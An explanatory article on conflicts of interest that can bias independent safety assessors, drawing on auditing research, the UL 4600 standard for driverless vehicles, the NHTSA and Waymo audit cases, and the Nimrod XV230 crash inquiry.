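# Conflicts of interest that can compromise an independent safety assessor

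## What an independent safety assessor does and what can bias one

An independent safety assessor is a person or body that judges the safety of a system, such as a railway signal, a military aircraft or a driverless car, without having designed, built or operated it. The assessor usually gives this judgement shortly before somebody decides whether to put the system into use. Companies that develop advanced AI have begun to let separate organisations, called outside evaluators, do similar work by testing their models or reviewing their safety practices. Other people rely on an assessor's opinion because they expect the assessor to have nothing to gain from it, but often the assessor does. A conflict of interest is an interest that gives an assessor a reason to prefer one finding, whether or not it changes the finding. Few assessors have no conflicts, if only because somebody pays them.

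### The task

Four British engineering and computing institutions support the ISA Working Group, whose *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) opens by defining the assessor's job as judging whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. The assessor needs to judge both because a system can meet every requirement and still kill someone if the requirements are wrong.

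To reach a judgement, the assessor learns the context, picks a strategy and gathers evidence by checking whether the project kept to its own plans, reading its documents and doing fresh analysis. The final yes or no depends on many small decisions that outsiders never see, such as how much of the system to examine, what evidence to ask for, how severe to call a weakness and how to word it. The working group wants the severity of the hazard to set the depth of the work. However, it also tells assessors to agree that depth with the customer, which is commercially sensible but gives a party with a stake in the answer some say in how hard the assessor looks.

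Design review, testing and regulation all overlap with an independent safety assessor's work. Engineers hold a design review to improve the design, and the reviewers often share the credit for the result. An assessor judges the worth of the evidence that testers produce, and may watch a critical test in person but will also want to know the test's purpose and the environment in which it ran. A regulator can forbid a launch, but an assessor can usually only give an opinion. In *Independence and Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks whether a company treats a negative opinion as a veto, as a list of repairs to finish before release, or as advice that senior managers may ignore.

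The assessor also does not write the safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ISA Working Group advises against even helping with it, because an assessor who has suggested a remedy has an interest in its success. The group sees no harm in general guidance early in a project, but detailed advice should come from somebody else.

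An independent assessor can work inside or outside the company. ERA's *Assessment body*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, covers competent individuals and organisations of both kinds. An inside assessor knows the system well but shares an employer with the people who built it, so some standards set different levels of required separation between the two within the organisation. An outside assessor has a different employer, but the company is that employer's customer. Appointment by a public body sometimes only partly removes this conflict. According to the European Commission's *Notified bodies*, an EU country designates the organisations that may assess certain products, and the manufacturer then chooses freely among them. The manufacturer loses that choice only where the authority assigns an assessor to each job.

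*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) contains model rules for these notified bodies, which give a fair idea of the conflicts of interest the legislators feared. With narrow exceptions, neither the body nor its assessing staff may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the products they assess. They may not sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They must be free from all pressures and inducements, "particularly financial", and the pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments or on the results. The pay rule covers salaries but not the body's revenue, so the body still earns more when manufacturers come back.

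### Conflicts in fact and in appearance

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, start from a US Institute of Medicine definition, under which a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a safety assessor, the primary interest is the safety of the people the system will affect. Money is the obvious secondary interest, and *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* adds professional advancement and the wish to favour family and friends. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* makes explicit that a conflict exists even if the risk never leads to a biased act. An assessor can therefore have a conflict of interest even when their finding is correct.

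Bero and Grundy would not count ambition as a conflict of interest. They argue that if every belief, friendship and hope of promotion counts, the problem seems hopeless and people focus less on money, where the evidence of bias is strongest. They would reserve the term for interests that a person could in principle give up, that push in a predictable direction and that can influence more than one individual. A scientist who wants fame, for example, may find it on either side of a dispute. This objection is a good one for scientists but applies less well to an assessor inside a company. If managers promote the people who approve launches on time, ambition pushes only towards approval, and the company could change how it promotes people. By Bero and Grundy's criteria, such a promotion system creates a conflict of interest, whereas an assessor's training or general caution is only an interest.

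An assessor is independent in fact if it is free of bias, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider would see it as free of bias. An assessor can have either without the other. Auditors of company accounts have long used this distinction, and GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, on the 2024 rules for US government audits, still calls for independence "of mind and appearance". In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) criticize American reforms for mostly repairing the appearance. Their example is a rule, widely praised as rotation, that required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but let the audit firm stay.

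Safeguards are measures that remove or weaken a conflict of interest. They include selling shares, giving the assessor a separate reporting line, and recusal, which means withdrawing the conflicted person from an assessment or from a decision within it. Another safeguard is a cooling-off period, a minimum time between working for a company and assessing it, or between assessing it and working for it. Any conflict that remains is the residual conflict, and how to weigh it is a separate problem.

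### The pressures

Koopman imagines an assessor who reports to the head of engineering at a robotaxi company. The head of engineering gets a large bonus if the assessor signs off on time, and threatens to fire an assessor who refuses and ruin their reputation in the industry. Koopman adds that a small fraction of this pressure would probably be enough to bias the assessor. The example is an argument from incentives and contains no data, but it helps separate pressures that usually occur together.

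| Pressure | Who holds the lever | When it acts | What it bends most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Whoever sets the launch date | At planning, then in the last weeks | Scope and evidence; later, severity |
| Performance review | The line manager | Every review cycle | Evidence, severity, wording |
| Promotion | Senior managers | Over years | Severity, where a finding hurts someone powerful |
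| Public value | Executives who answer to investors and the press | Around funding rounds and publication | Wording, and whether a written finding exists |
| Ownership stake | Nobody, once the assessor holds it | Until the assessor can sell | The final yes or no |
| Fees | Whoever picks and pays the assessor | Before the contract and at renewal | Scope, and the final yes or no |
| Hope of future work | The client, often without a word | Throughout | Severity and wording |

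Time-to-market pressure is pressure to finish or soften an assessment so that a product ships on schedule. The launch date determines how long the assessor has, and therefore how much of the system gets examined. As the date approaches, one more test would mean a delay attributed to the assessor, so it becomes tempting to call a weakness minor and leave it for the next release, even if nobody has asked for a false answer. In Koopman's account, the pressure reaches even the chief executive, whom the board will fire if a late launch makes the company miss its next funding round.

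Performance reviews and promotions can bias assessors who are employed by the company. A manager's annual rating partly reflects an assessor's reputation, so an assessor known for being difficult has a reason to phrase the next finding more gently. If the manager counts completed assessments, an assessor can get a better rating by asking for less evidence. The EU rule on pay covers the number of assessments as well as their results, presumably for this reason. The effect of promotion is slower and harder to see. The people who decide on promotions may run the projects that the assessor examines, and an assessor can keep a respectable record while softening the two or three findings that would have hurt those people.

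Public value is the company's market valuation and public standing, which an adverse finding could lower. Executives who worry about it seldom need to change the verdict. They can ask for a milder summary, or for a spoken opinion so that there is no paper trail if things go wrong later. Even an employee without shares depends on public value for a salary. An ownership stake, meaning shares, options or similar rights, ties personal wealth to it as well. Koopman describes an assessor whom no manager has told to say yes, but who has a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if a "no" makes the company miss its date. Shares in a competitor would bias the assessor towards "no" instead. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* rates shareholding as a great risk in medicine. It also assumes rather than shows, though plausibly,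 that the risk grows with the sum at stake.

Fees matter most for outside assessors. Moore and colleagues observe that clients choose their auditors and are more likely to switch after a critical report. Some firms sell audits at a discount to win clients who will later buy more profitable services. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profit. Whether those fees biased the audits is disputed. Moore and colleagues also concede that they have only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors harms audit quality. Research has not settled whether large firms are less influenced by the risk of losing a client, and even at a large firm, a partner's career can depend on one account.

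The hope of future work with a company can bias an assessor even if the company has not offered any. Auditors at all levels take jobs with companies they have audited, and an assessor who wants such a job has a reason to seem accommodating from the first meeting.

### How honest people reach biased findings

Moore and colleagues think that few conflicted experts knowingly misrepresent the truth for money. They describe "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressure that most professionals do not notice. People with a stake in a conclusion look first for evidence in its favour, and they examine contrary evidence more harshly when it is too plain to ignore. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to write one themselves. This should worry safety assessors, who mostly respond to a safety case that the developer wrote.

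Small concessions then make it harder for an assessor to object later. In the authors' illustration, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it in time, and by the fourth both are hiding what they did. The authors offer this sequence as a hypothesis. It matters for deterrence because losing a client is immediate and certain, while a lawsuit is distant and may never come. Max Bazerman, one of the four authors, went further in testimony that appears in the SEC's *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, arguing that attempts to deter an unconscious bias are "doomed to failure" and that publicising the conflict is unlikely to help much either.

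Several of the same researchers later tested the idea. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five accounting problems to which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time, and the second group 21 percent. The gap is modest, and the difference on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, was not statistically significant. But the manipulation was only a line or two of text, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably put participants on guard. The experiment did not support the idea about other people's proposals, since auditors who worked out their own figure before seeing the client's were no stricter.

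Another experiment by Moore and colleagues had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their side, the agents privately valued the company and earned a bonus if they came close to impartial experts' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

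How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private beliefs. A fixed fee, a share in the outcome and the prospect of future business all left the same gap, and in another experiment so did getting to know the client personally. Being on a side was enough to produce the gap, which undermines the belief that a flat fee makes an assessor neutral. The sums were only a few dollars, though, so the result doesn't show that a few million in options would be harmless.

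A study of court experts was a more stringent test, because the participants thought the work was real. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. Experts' choice of which side to work for may add to this bias. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work selectively for the defence. A company that can choose its assessor may likewise find one who already favours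 it, and so have no need to apply pressure.

The effect does not always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous abuse case to 159 people with relevant training, more than half of them students. The side that hired them did not significantly affect their final ratings of the allegation, but it slightly affected which evidence they called most compelling. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference. This suggests checking safety assessments for bias in how the assessor chose and weighed evidence, even when the verdict seems sound.

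Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that the case against auditors took too little account of reforms that had changed the incentives of both clients and auditors, and asked for more research. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson has a point, and the later experiments do not answer it, because their participants did not face lawsuits or ruined reputations. Still, the pressures would cancel out only if the distant threat of punishment almost exactly balanced the immediate wish to please the client, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

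Asking assessors whether they are biased will not settle the question. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reviews surveys in which forensic evaluators saw bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves and trusted willpower and introspection to correct it. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun", Daniel Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

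## Self-driving cars: what the UL 4600 standard asks of an assessor

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, sets rules on whom assessors answer to, what they have worked on and what they must disclose. Such rules can do more than an instruction to be impartial, which achieves little because assessors are poor judges of their own bias. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit organisation that writes safety standards, published UL 4600 in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to an event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

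### A standard for the argument rather than the car

Under UL 4600, the developer writes a safety case for its vehicle; the standard contains no driving test. "We're standardizing the safety case", Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering. Most of the first edition's 281 pages list things that a developer might overlook, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on fresh black asphalt. The developer works through the entries that matter for its vehicle.

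According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical release decisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a vehicle is safe under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the safety case also defines "safe". The standard allows this latitude because in 2020 the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and a fixed test might have suited only some designs.

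This latitude makes the assessor's position harder, though. Someone who checks brakes against a required stopping distance can point to the number when a manager complains, but an assessor using UL 4600 has to defend an opinion about whether an argument is convincing, often against colleagues who know the vehicle better. The auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment leaned towards the client on problems that the rules did not clearly answer, and many questions about a safety case are of that kind. Firmer criteria do not seem close. In a June talk reported by James (2026), Koopman said that "everyone is struggling" with how to judge the safety of AI systems that act in the physical world, including robotaxis.

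### Self-assessment, independent assessment and the employee assessor

UL 4600 calls for both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a set of unofficial answers that a principal contributor last updated in September 2021, explains that experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case in the self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether its parts connect, so that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

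On this description, the people with the most to gain from a launch make the deepest technical judgements. The independent assessor's job is also narrower than the one the ISA Working Group describes, in which the assessor judges whether the safety requirements are right. However, a manager would find it harder to talk an assessor out of a finding from an audit of completeness, because a missing hazard is easier to prove than a weak argument. The 2021 answers describe the original design. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition of the standard, revised the assessment requirements and renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment". A third edition followed in 2023.

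UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the developer. This is consistent with another of its rules, that a developer need not show any technical information in the safety case to outsiders, because a compulsory outside assessor would have to see that information. An outside firm would also have a conflict of interest, since the developer would be paying its fees. Koopman nevertheless encourages companies to use an outside firm, and Mobility Engineering lists TÜV, Intertek and Lloyd's Register among the candidates.

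Underwriters Laboratories does not sell assessments, so it earns nothing when a company orders one. A separate for-profit company called UL does sell them, and according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, it belongs to the panel that votes on the standard. A seller of assessments therefore has some influence over what an assessment involves, but only a small amount, because the panel that approved the first edition had 31 members, including people from Uber, Nissan, an insurer and a consumer group.

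### The requirements for independence

Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are competent to do it and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular outcome, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement. Most definitions of independence leave out competence. Koopman includes it because a company that wants approval can pick a reviewer who cannot follow the technical argument and so will not find fault with the engineers' account. Koopman's example is a review board for a machine-learning system whose members know operations and general system safety well but have only a shallow knowledge of machine learning. Such a board may give the company the answer it wants even if it has no conflict of interest. The board as a whole has to cover the subject, though not every member needs every skill.

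According to Koopman, UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose any potential conflict of interest and the basis for considering them competent. Disclosure lets other people discount an opinion or ask for a recusal, but it does not remove the interest, and it works best for interests that are easy to name, such as shares. Koopman counts fear of dismissal and close friendship with the people under review as threats to independence, but few employees will write that their manager dislikes bad news.

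Reviewers must also have had no part in engineering the product, so that nobody assesses their own work. A consulting firm may help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but the same team cannot do both. This rule costs consultants money, because a team that has spent months learning a vehicle is well placed to sell both services.

The reviewers' management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. People can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" separate, especially in a small company, where both chains soon lead to the same chief executive.

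Section 17.3.2 of the standard adds a requirement for life-critical systems, which presumably include any car without a driver. According to Koopman, an external organisation must confirm that the assessor is independent, and that organisation must itself be accredited to evaluate assessors. This is probably the most valuable of the requirements, because the assessor and the employer no longer decide between themselves whether the assessor is independent. It also makes it easier to accept that the standard allows employees to serve as assessors. An accreditor can inspect reporting lines, contracts and shareholdings, but is less likely to learn about informal pressure, such as a vice-president visiting the assessor the week before launch.

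Koopman helped write the standard and so has some interest in its reputation, but treats independence as a problem that no list of rules fully covers. The third edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), likewise describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

### What an organisation chart misses

Older standards measure independence mostly by distance on the organisation chart. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, has four levels of independence, I0 to I3. Koopman summarises I0 and I1 as a check by somebody other than the work's author, I2 as one from outside the author's team, and I3 as one from outside the author's department.

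IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires assessors to be more independent where the danger is greater. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* lists the minimum independence for each level. An independent person is enough at SIL 1 and acceptable at SIL 2, though a separate department is preferable at SIL 2. SIL 3 requires at least a separate department, and preferably a separate organisation. SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. According to Intertek (2026), this independence is meant to protect against people confirming their own beliefs as well as against technical error. Both companies sell assessments and would gain from a strict reading, but the grading comes from the standard itself.

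| Assessor's distance from the work | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | Pressure that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | I0, I1 | Minimum at SIL 1 and SIL 2 | The manager they share with the author |
| Another team | I2 | No separate step | The head of the department |
| Another department | I3 | Preferred at SIL 2, minimum at SIL 3 | The chief executive; share options |
| Another organisation | No separate step | Preferred at SIL 3, compulsory at SIL 4 | Fees and the hope of future work |

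The ISO scale covers independence only up to the level of the department. Koopman thinks it assumes a traditional car company and ignores what can go wrong in higher management. In a large carmaker, a late launch may not harm the safety department's budget or its employees' careers. But in a start-up that needs its next funding round, everyone from the test driver to the chief executive may depend on meeting the launch date.

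In Koopman's robotaxi example, the assessor works for a head of engineering whose bonus depends on prompt approval. This arrangement could satisfy I1 if the assessor did none of the design work. Moving the assessor to a separate safety department would meet I3 and remove the head of engineering's power to fire the assessor. But the chief executive, whose job also depends on prompt approval, would still have a reason to want it. Koopman expects many insiders in such a company to gamble that any serious accident will happen after they have received their bonuses or sold their shares.

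The head of engineering threatens to replace an assessor who refuses to approve the launch with "someone who will." An assessor who believes this, and who may have a sick relative to support, would expect a refusal to end their job and delay the launch by only a few weeks. An honest person could conclude that refusing would achieve nothing. Protecting the assessor from dismissal is therefore not enough, and the company also has to keep the negative finding on file, where a successor must respond to it.

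### The price of a "no"

Koopman's other example is an assessor with a few million dollars in stock options, who could meet the independence requirements at every level of ISO 26262. Hypothetical figures give an idea of how strong the incentive is.

Suppose the assessor privately thinks the car is not ready, but holds stock options that will be worth $3 million if it launches on time. If the assessor says no, there is an 80 percent chance that the company will miss its launch date, which would make the options worthless. If the assessor says yes, the car will launch on time, but there is a 5 percent chance of a serious crash before the assessor can sell. A crash would make the options worthless and cost the assessor another $1 million in lost earnings and legal bills.

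A "yes" is then worth 0.95 × $3 million minus 0.05 × $1 million, or $2.8 million. A "no" is worth 0.2 × $3 million, or $0.6 million. The assessor is $2.2 million better off approving a car they believe is not ready.

Now suppose that, before the company repairs the fault, the early launch causes on average two more deaths than it prevents. Most of this harm comes later, when the fleet is large and the assessor has sold. At a round $10 million per death, the public loses $20 million. The assessor's exposure to a crash is 5 percent of $4 million, or $0.2 million, a hundredth of the public's loss.

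The same sum works for other values. Let *V* be the value of the options, *q* the chance that a "no" destroys them, *p* the chance of a crash before the assessor can sell, and *L* the assessor's other losses after a crash. Approval pays better whenever

*p* < *qV* / (*V* + *L*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 60 percent, so a purely selfish assessor would approve the car unless the chance of a serious crash within the selling period were higher than that. With *p* at 5 percent, options worth more than about $67,000 would make approval the better deal, which fits Koopman's suspicion that modest pressure can corrupt an assessment.

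Taking away the options works better than making the assessor hold the shares for longer. With a longer wait, a late crash would hurt the assessor too, but even if the wait raised the chance of a crash before the sale to 30 percent, a "yes" would still be worth $1.8 million, three times as much as a "no". Without the options, the assessor gains nothing from approval and still risks $1 million after a crash. This creates a slight bias towards caution, so the assessor may reject cars that are safe enough, though at these values the expected loss is only $50,000.

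The calculation leaves out conscience, and some people would not act against theirs for $2.2 million. It also assumes the decision is deliberate, but the experiments on auditors and court experts suggest otherwise. An assessor with these options would more likely come to feel that the evidence was good enough.

### What happens after a "no"

The size of the incentive depends on whether a "no" is a veto, a list of compulsory repairs or only advice, the three meanings Koopman distinguishes. Suppose a repair list creates a 30 percent chance of missing the launch date and ignored advice creates none. If the developer ignores the advice, the car launches anyway and may still crash, but an assessor who objected in writing keeps their reputation and avoids the $1 million loss.

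| Effect of a "no" | Worth of "no" to the assessor | Worth of "yes" | Gain from saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | $0.60 million | $2.80 million | $2.20 million |
| Compulsory repairs | $2.10 million | $2.80 million | $0.70 million |
| Advice that managers ignore | $2.85 million | $2.80 million | −$0.05 million |

An assessor who holds stock options in the company risks the least money by being honest when the assessment has no effect on what the company does. A veto protects the public most, but it is also the power the assessor has the strongest financial reason not to use, so a company should remove the options before granting one. Requiring the company to fix every problem the assessor lists reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it, because the assessor then has a reason to list fewer problems and to call the expensive ones minor.

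The last row also assumes the assessor put the objection in writing. An assessor who objected only in conversation may be unable to prove it after a crash. The $1 million loss then applies again, and the small financial reward for honesty falls to zero.

Koopman proposes that companies require a positive independent assessment before any release. The pressure to meet a date would then become pressure to pass the assessment, and senior managers could cite the assessment to justify a delay. This seems right for the engineers, who would have a reason to fix the car. But it would also give everyone whose bonus depends on the launch a stronger reason to use any influence they still have over the assessor's pay or career. Koopman concedes that any incentive system can go wrong. The rule therefore depends on the separate management chain and the outside accreditation.

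UL 4600 does not settle the matter, because ethical release decisions are outside its scope. A company receives no special certificate for conforming to the standard and might never announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Presumably, a company could also keep an assessor's refusal private.

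When a company presents an independent advisory board as its guarantee of safety, Koopman suggests that journalists ask whether the board can veto a release until the company has dealt with the board's concerns.

### A regulator's version

A regulator could give an assessor's finding more weight. In December 2024, NHTSA (2024), the US road safety agency, proposed a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles called AV STEP. Applicants would have to submit an assessment by an independent third party, which would rule out the employee assessor that UL 4600 permits. The assessor would examine nine aspects of the safety case, including how the company identifies hazards, which safety indicators it relies on and whether its software tools predict the vehicle's performance accurately. The agency called the result "informative but not determinative", meaning that a favourable assessment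 would not guarantee admission.

The proposal would also have the assessor look at the company's leadership. NHTSA observed that well-written reporting policies may have no effect if leaders put development milestones first and so quietly discourage staff from raising concerns. Looking at leadership can reveal this kind of pressure, which an organisation chart doesn't show. However, it is much harder for an assessor to write this about a paying client than to note a missing test.

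Another part of the proposal is in tension with the rule against helping to engineer the product. The assessor would judge the vehicle against industry standards, and would also recommend which standards the company should meet and how to close any remaining safety gaps. If the same assessor later reviewed the updated vehicle, it would be judging its own advice. The agency would also let an assessor reuse an earlier review that the company had commissioned for internal purposes, after verifying its approach, its results and whether it still applied. That saves work, but it could let a company bring a friendlier assessor's findings into the application.

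NHTSA asked for comments on the qualifications and disclosures it should require of assessors. Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' trade group, replied in March 2025 with suggested changes to the independent assessment. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question for regulators on whether the applicant has shown that "competent and qualified independent auditors" have passed its safety case. Most of the difficulty in answering it lies in deciding which auditors are independent.

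### Outside assessors at work

In November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed the company's policies for making claims, gathering evidence and maintaining the safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors also spent several days on site reviewing remote assistance, in which people give the cars extra information in confusing situations. The audits found that both programmes followed industry guidance, and that the safety case programme also met the international standard ISO 15026-2.

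These audits examined how Waymo manages its work. A company can follow a good process for writing safety cases and still have a weak safety case, so the result is only indirect evidence that the cars are safe. Waymo drew a larger conclusion, that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence". A client that writes the announcement can present a finding more favorably without pressuring the assessor to change its wording.

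Passing an audit is also weaker evidence if the company helped to shape the criteria than if they came from elsewhere. Both audits used guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. When TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews a year earlier, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". Companies with operating experience ought still to contribute to such guidance, since few others have that experience.

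In its November announcement, Waymo named the auditor, the subjects and the guidance, but did not mention the fee, a conflict of interest statement or a published audit report. These omissions are not evidence of bias, and TÜV SÜD may well have declared its interests privately. But three reviews in about a year make Waymo a repeat customer, and readers cannot tell from the announcement how much that business matters to the auditors or what would have happened if they had found a serious problem.

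UL 4600 also has supporters among driverless truck companies. ULSE, the organisation that now maintains the standard, quotes the trucking company Gatik, which called it "the ideal foundation" for its safety case framework. Such a framework determines how a company argues that its trucks are safe. The company has to disclose separately whether anyone independent has accepted that argument.

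## The Nimrod crash and the British code for safety assessors

An assessor from a separate company can still approve a system without examining it. After handover meetings in 2004, the defence technology company QinetiQ signed off the manufacturer's work on a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. QinetiQ was a separate organisation from the manufacturer, which is the most independence IEC 61508 requires, even for the most dangerous systems. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

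### What QinetiQ signed

Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), whose executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that engineers had introduced design flaws when they fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979, and modified the aircraft for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

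A safety case was the best chance to find these flaws, and new regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as "independent advisor". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

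BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open", meaning their assessment was unfinished, and 30 percent "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, number H73, was both Open and Unclassified. The ministry's project team later rated it "Tolerable".

QinetiQ's job included checking that BAE Systems had rated the risks properly and supplied evidence that control measures were in place. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the person it sent to the critical handover meeting knew too little about the work. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, QinetiQ's task manager either signed off BAE's reports without reading them or approved the sign-off. Haddon-Cave called the company's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

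At the handover meetings, BAE Systems' representatives misled QinetiQ by giving the impression that the task was complete and deliberately not disclosing how many hazards were still open. This excuses QinetiQ only a little, because a customer hires an independent adviser partly in case the supplier's account is incomplete, and anyone who had opened the reports would presumably have seen the gaps.

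Haddon-Cave also criticised the project team for failing to appoint a proper Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. Because a company with "independent" in its title attended the meetings, the team may have felt that it had an auditor.

### Pressure on the customer

Most of the pressure that Haddon-Cave documented fell on the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its output costs by 20 percent in five years while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on its aircraft. The Nimrods also had to fly for longer than planned because their replacement was late. The head of the project team felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above the team. A former senior officer recalled that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but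 by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets to get ahead.

In this case the promotion incentive affected the people who would receive the assessor's opinion. Haddon-Cave found that the team's leader and a colleague gave the safety case too little attention because they were preoccupied with the savings and reorganisation. Customers in that position want a signature and have little time to check the work supporting it. An adviser can please them by being quick and agreeable, without being asked.

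In the executive summary, though, Haddon-Cave mentions no pressure on QinetiQ from the customer or the schedule. The work he describes as rushed was BAE's. There was also no launch date in the usual sense, because XV230 had entered service in 1969. Approval had no visible effect, whereas a serious objection might have grounded aircraft that the ministry needed in two wars.

Haddon-Cave attributed the poor safety case mainly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That belief could mislead even an assessor with no financial interest. The Nimrod case is therefore better evidence of how little an assessor's signature can mean than of the effects of a conflict of interest.

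### QinetiQ's privatisation

QinetiQ moved from public to private ownership while work on the safety case was under way. In the executive summary, Haddon-Cave neither blames the company's conduct on privatisation nor mentions the sale. He does recommend fixing flaws in the "triangular relationships" between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and his chapter on the ministry lists outsourcing to industry among the upheavals of the period. These criticisms concern how the ministry divided up the work, and they would apply to a publicly owned adviser too.

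According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the ministry created the company in 2001 and sold shares to the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, in February 2003. Managers and employees could receive up to 20 percent of the equity. A "Compliance Regime" was meant to protect the independence of QinetiQ's advice. The ministry had decided to sell only a minority of the shares, so it still had a large stake in its own independent adviser at the 2004 handover.

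The ministry was also the main customer of its adviser, QinetiQ. The Register (2007), quoting the audit office, reported that the ministry provided about 57 percent of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly through contracts awarded without competition. Such dependence is a reason to please the customer, but the lack of competition reduces that pressure, since a supplier with few rivals has less to fear from an unwelcome report.

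The employees' shares probably mattered less than the fees, because a single advisory task could hardly affect the value of a company with annual revenues of £1.1 billion.

### The replies

BAE Systems first responded by email that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*). In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company's staff had deliberately kept information from a customer.

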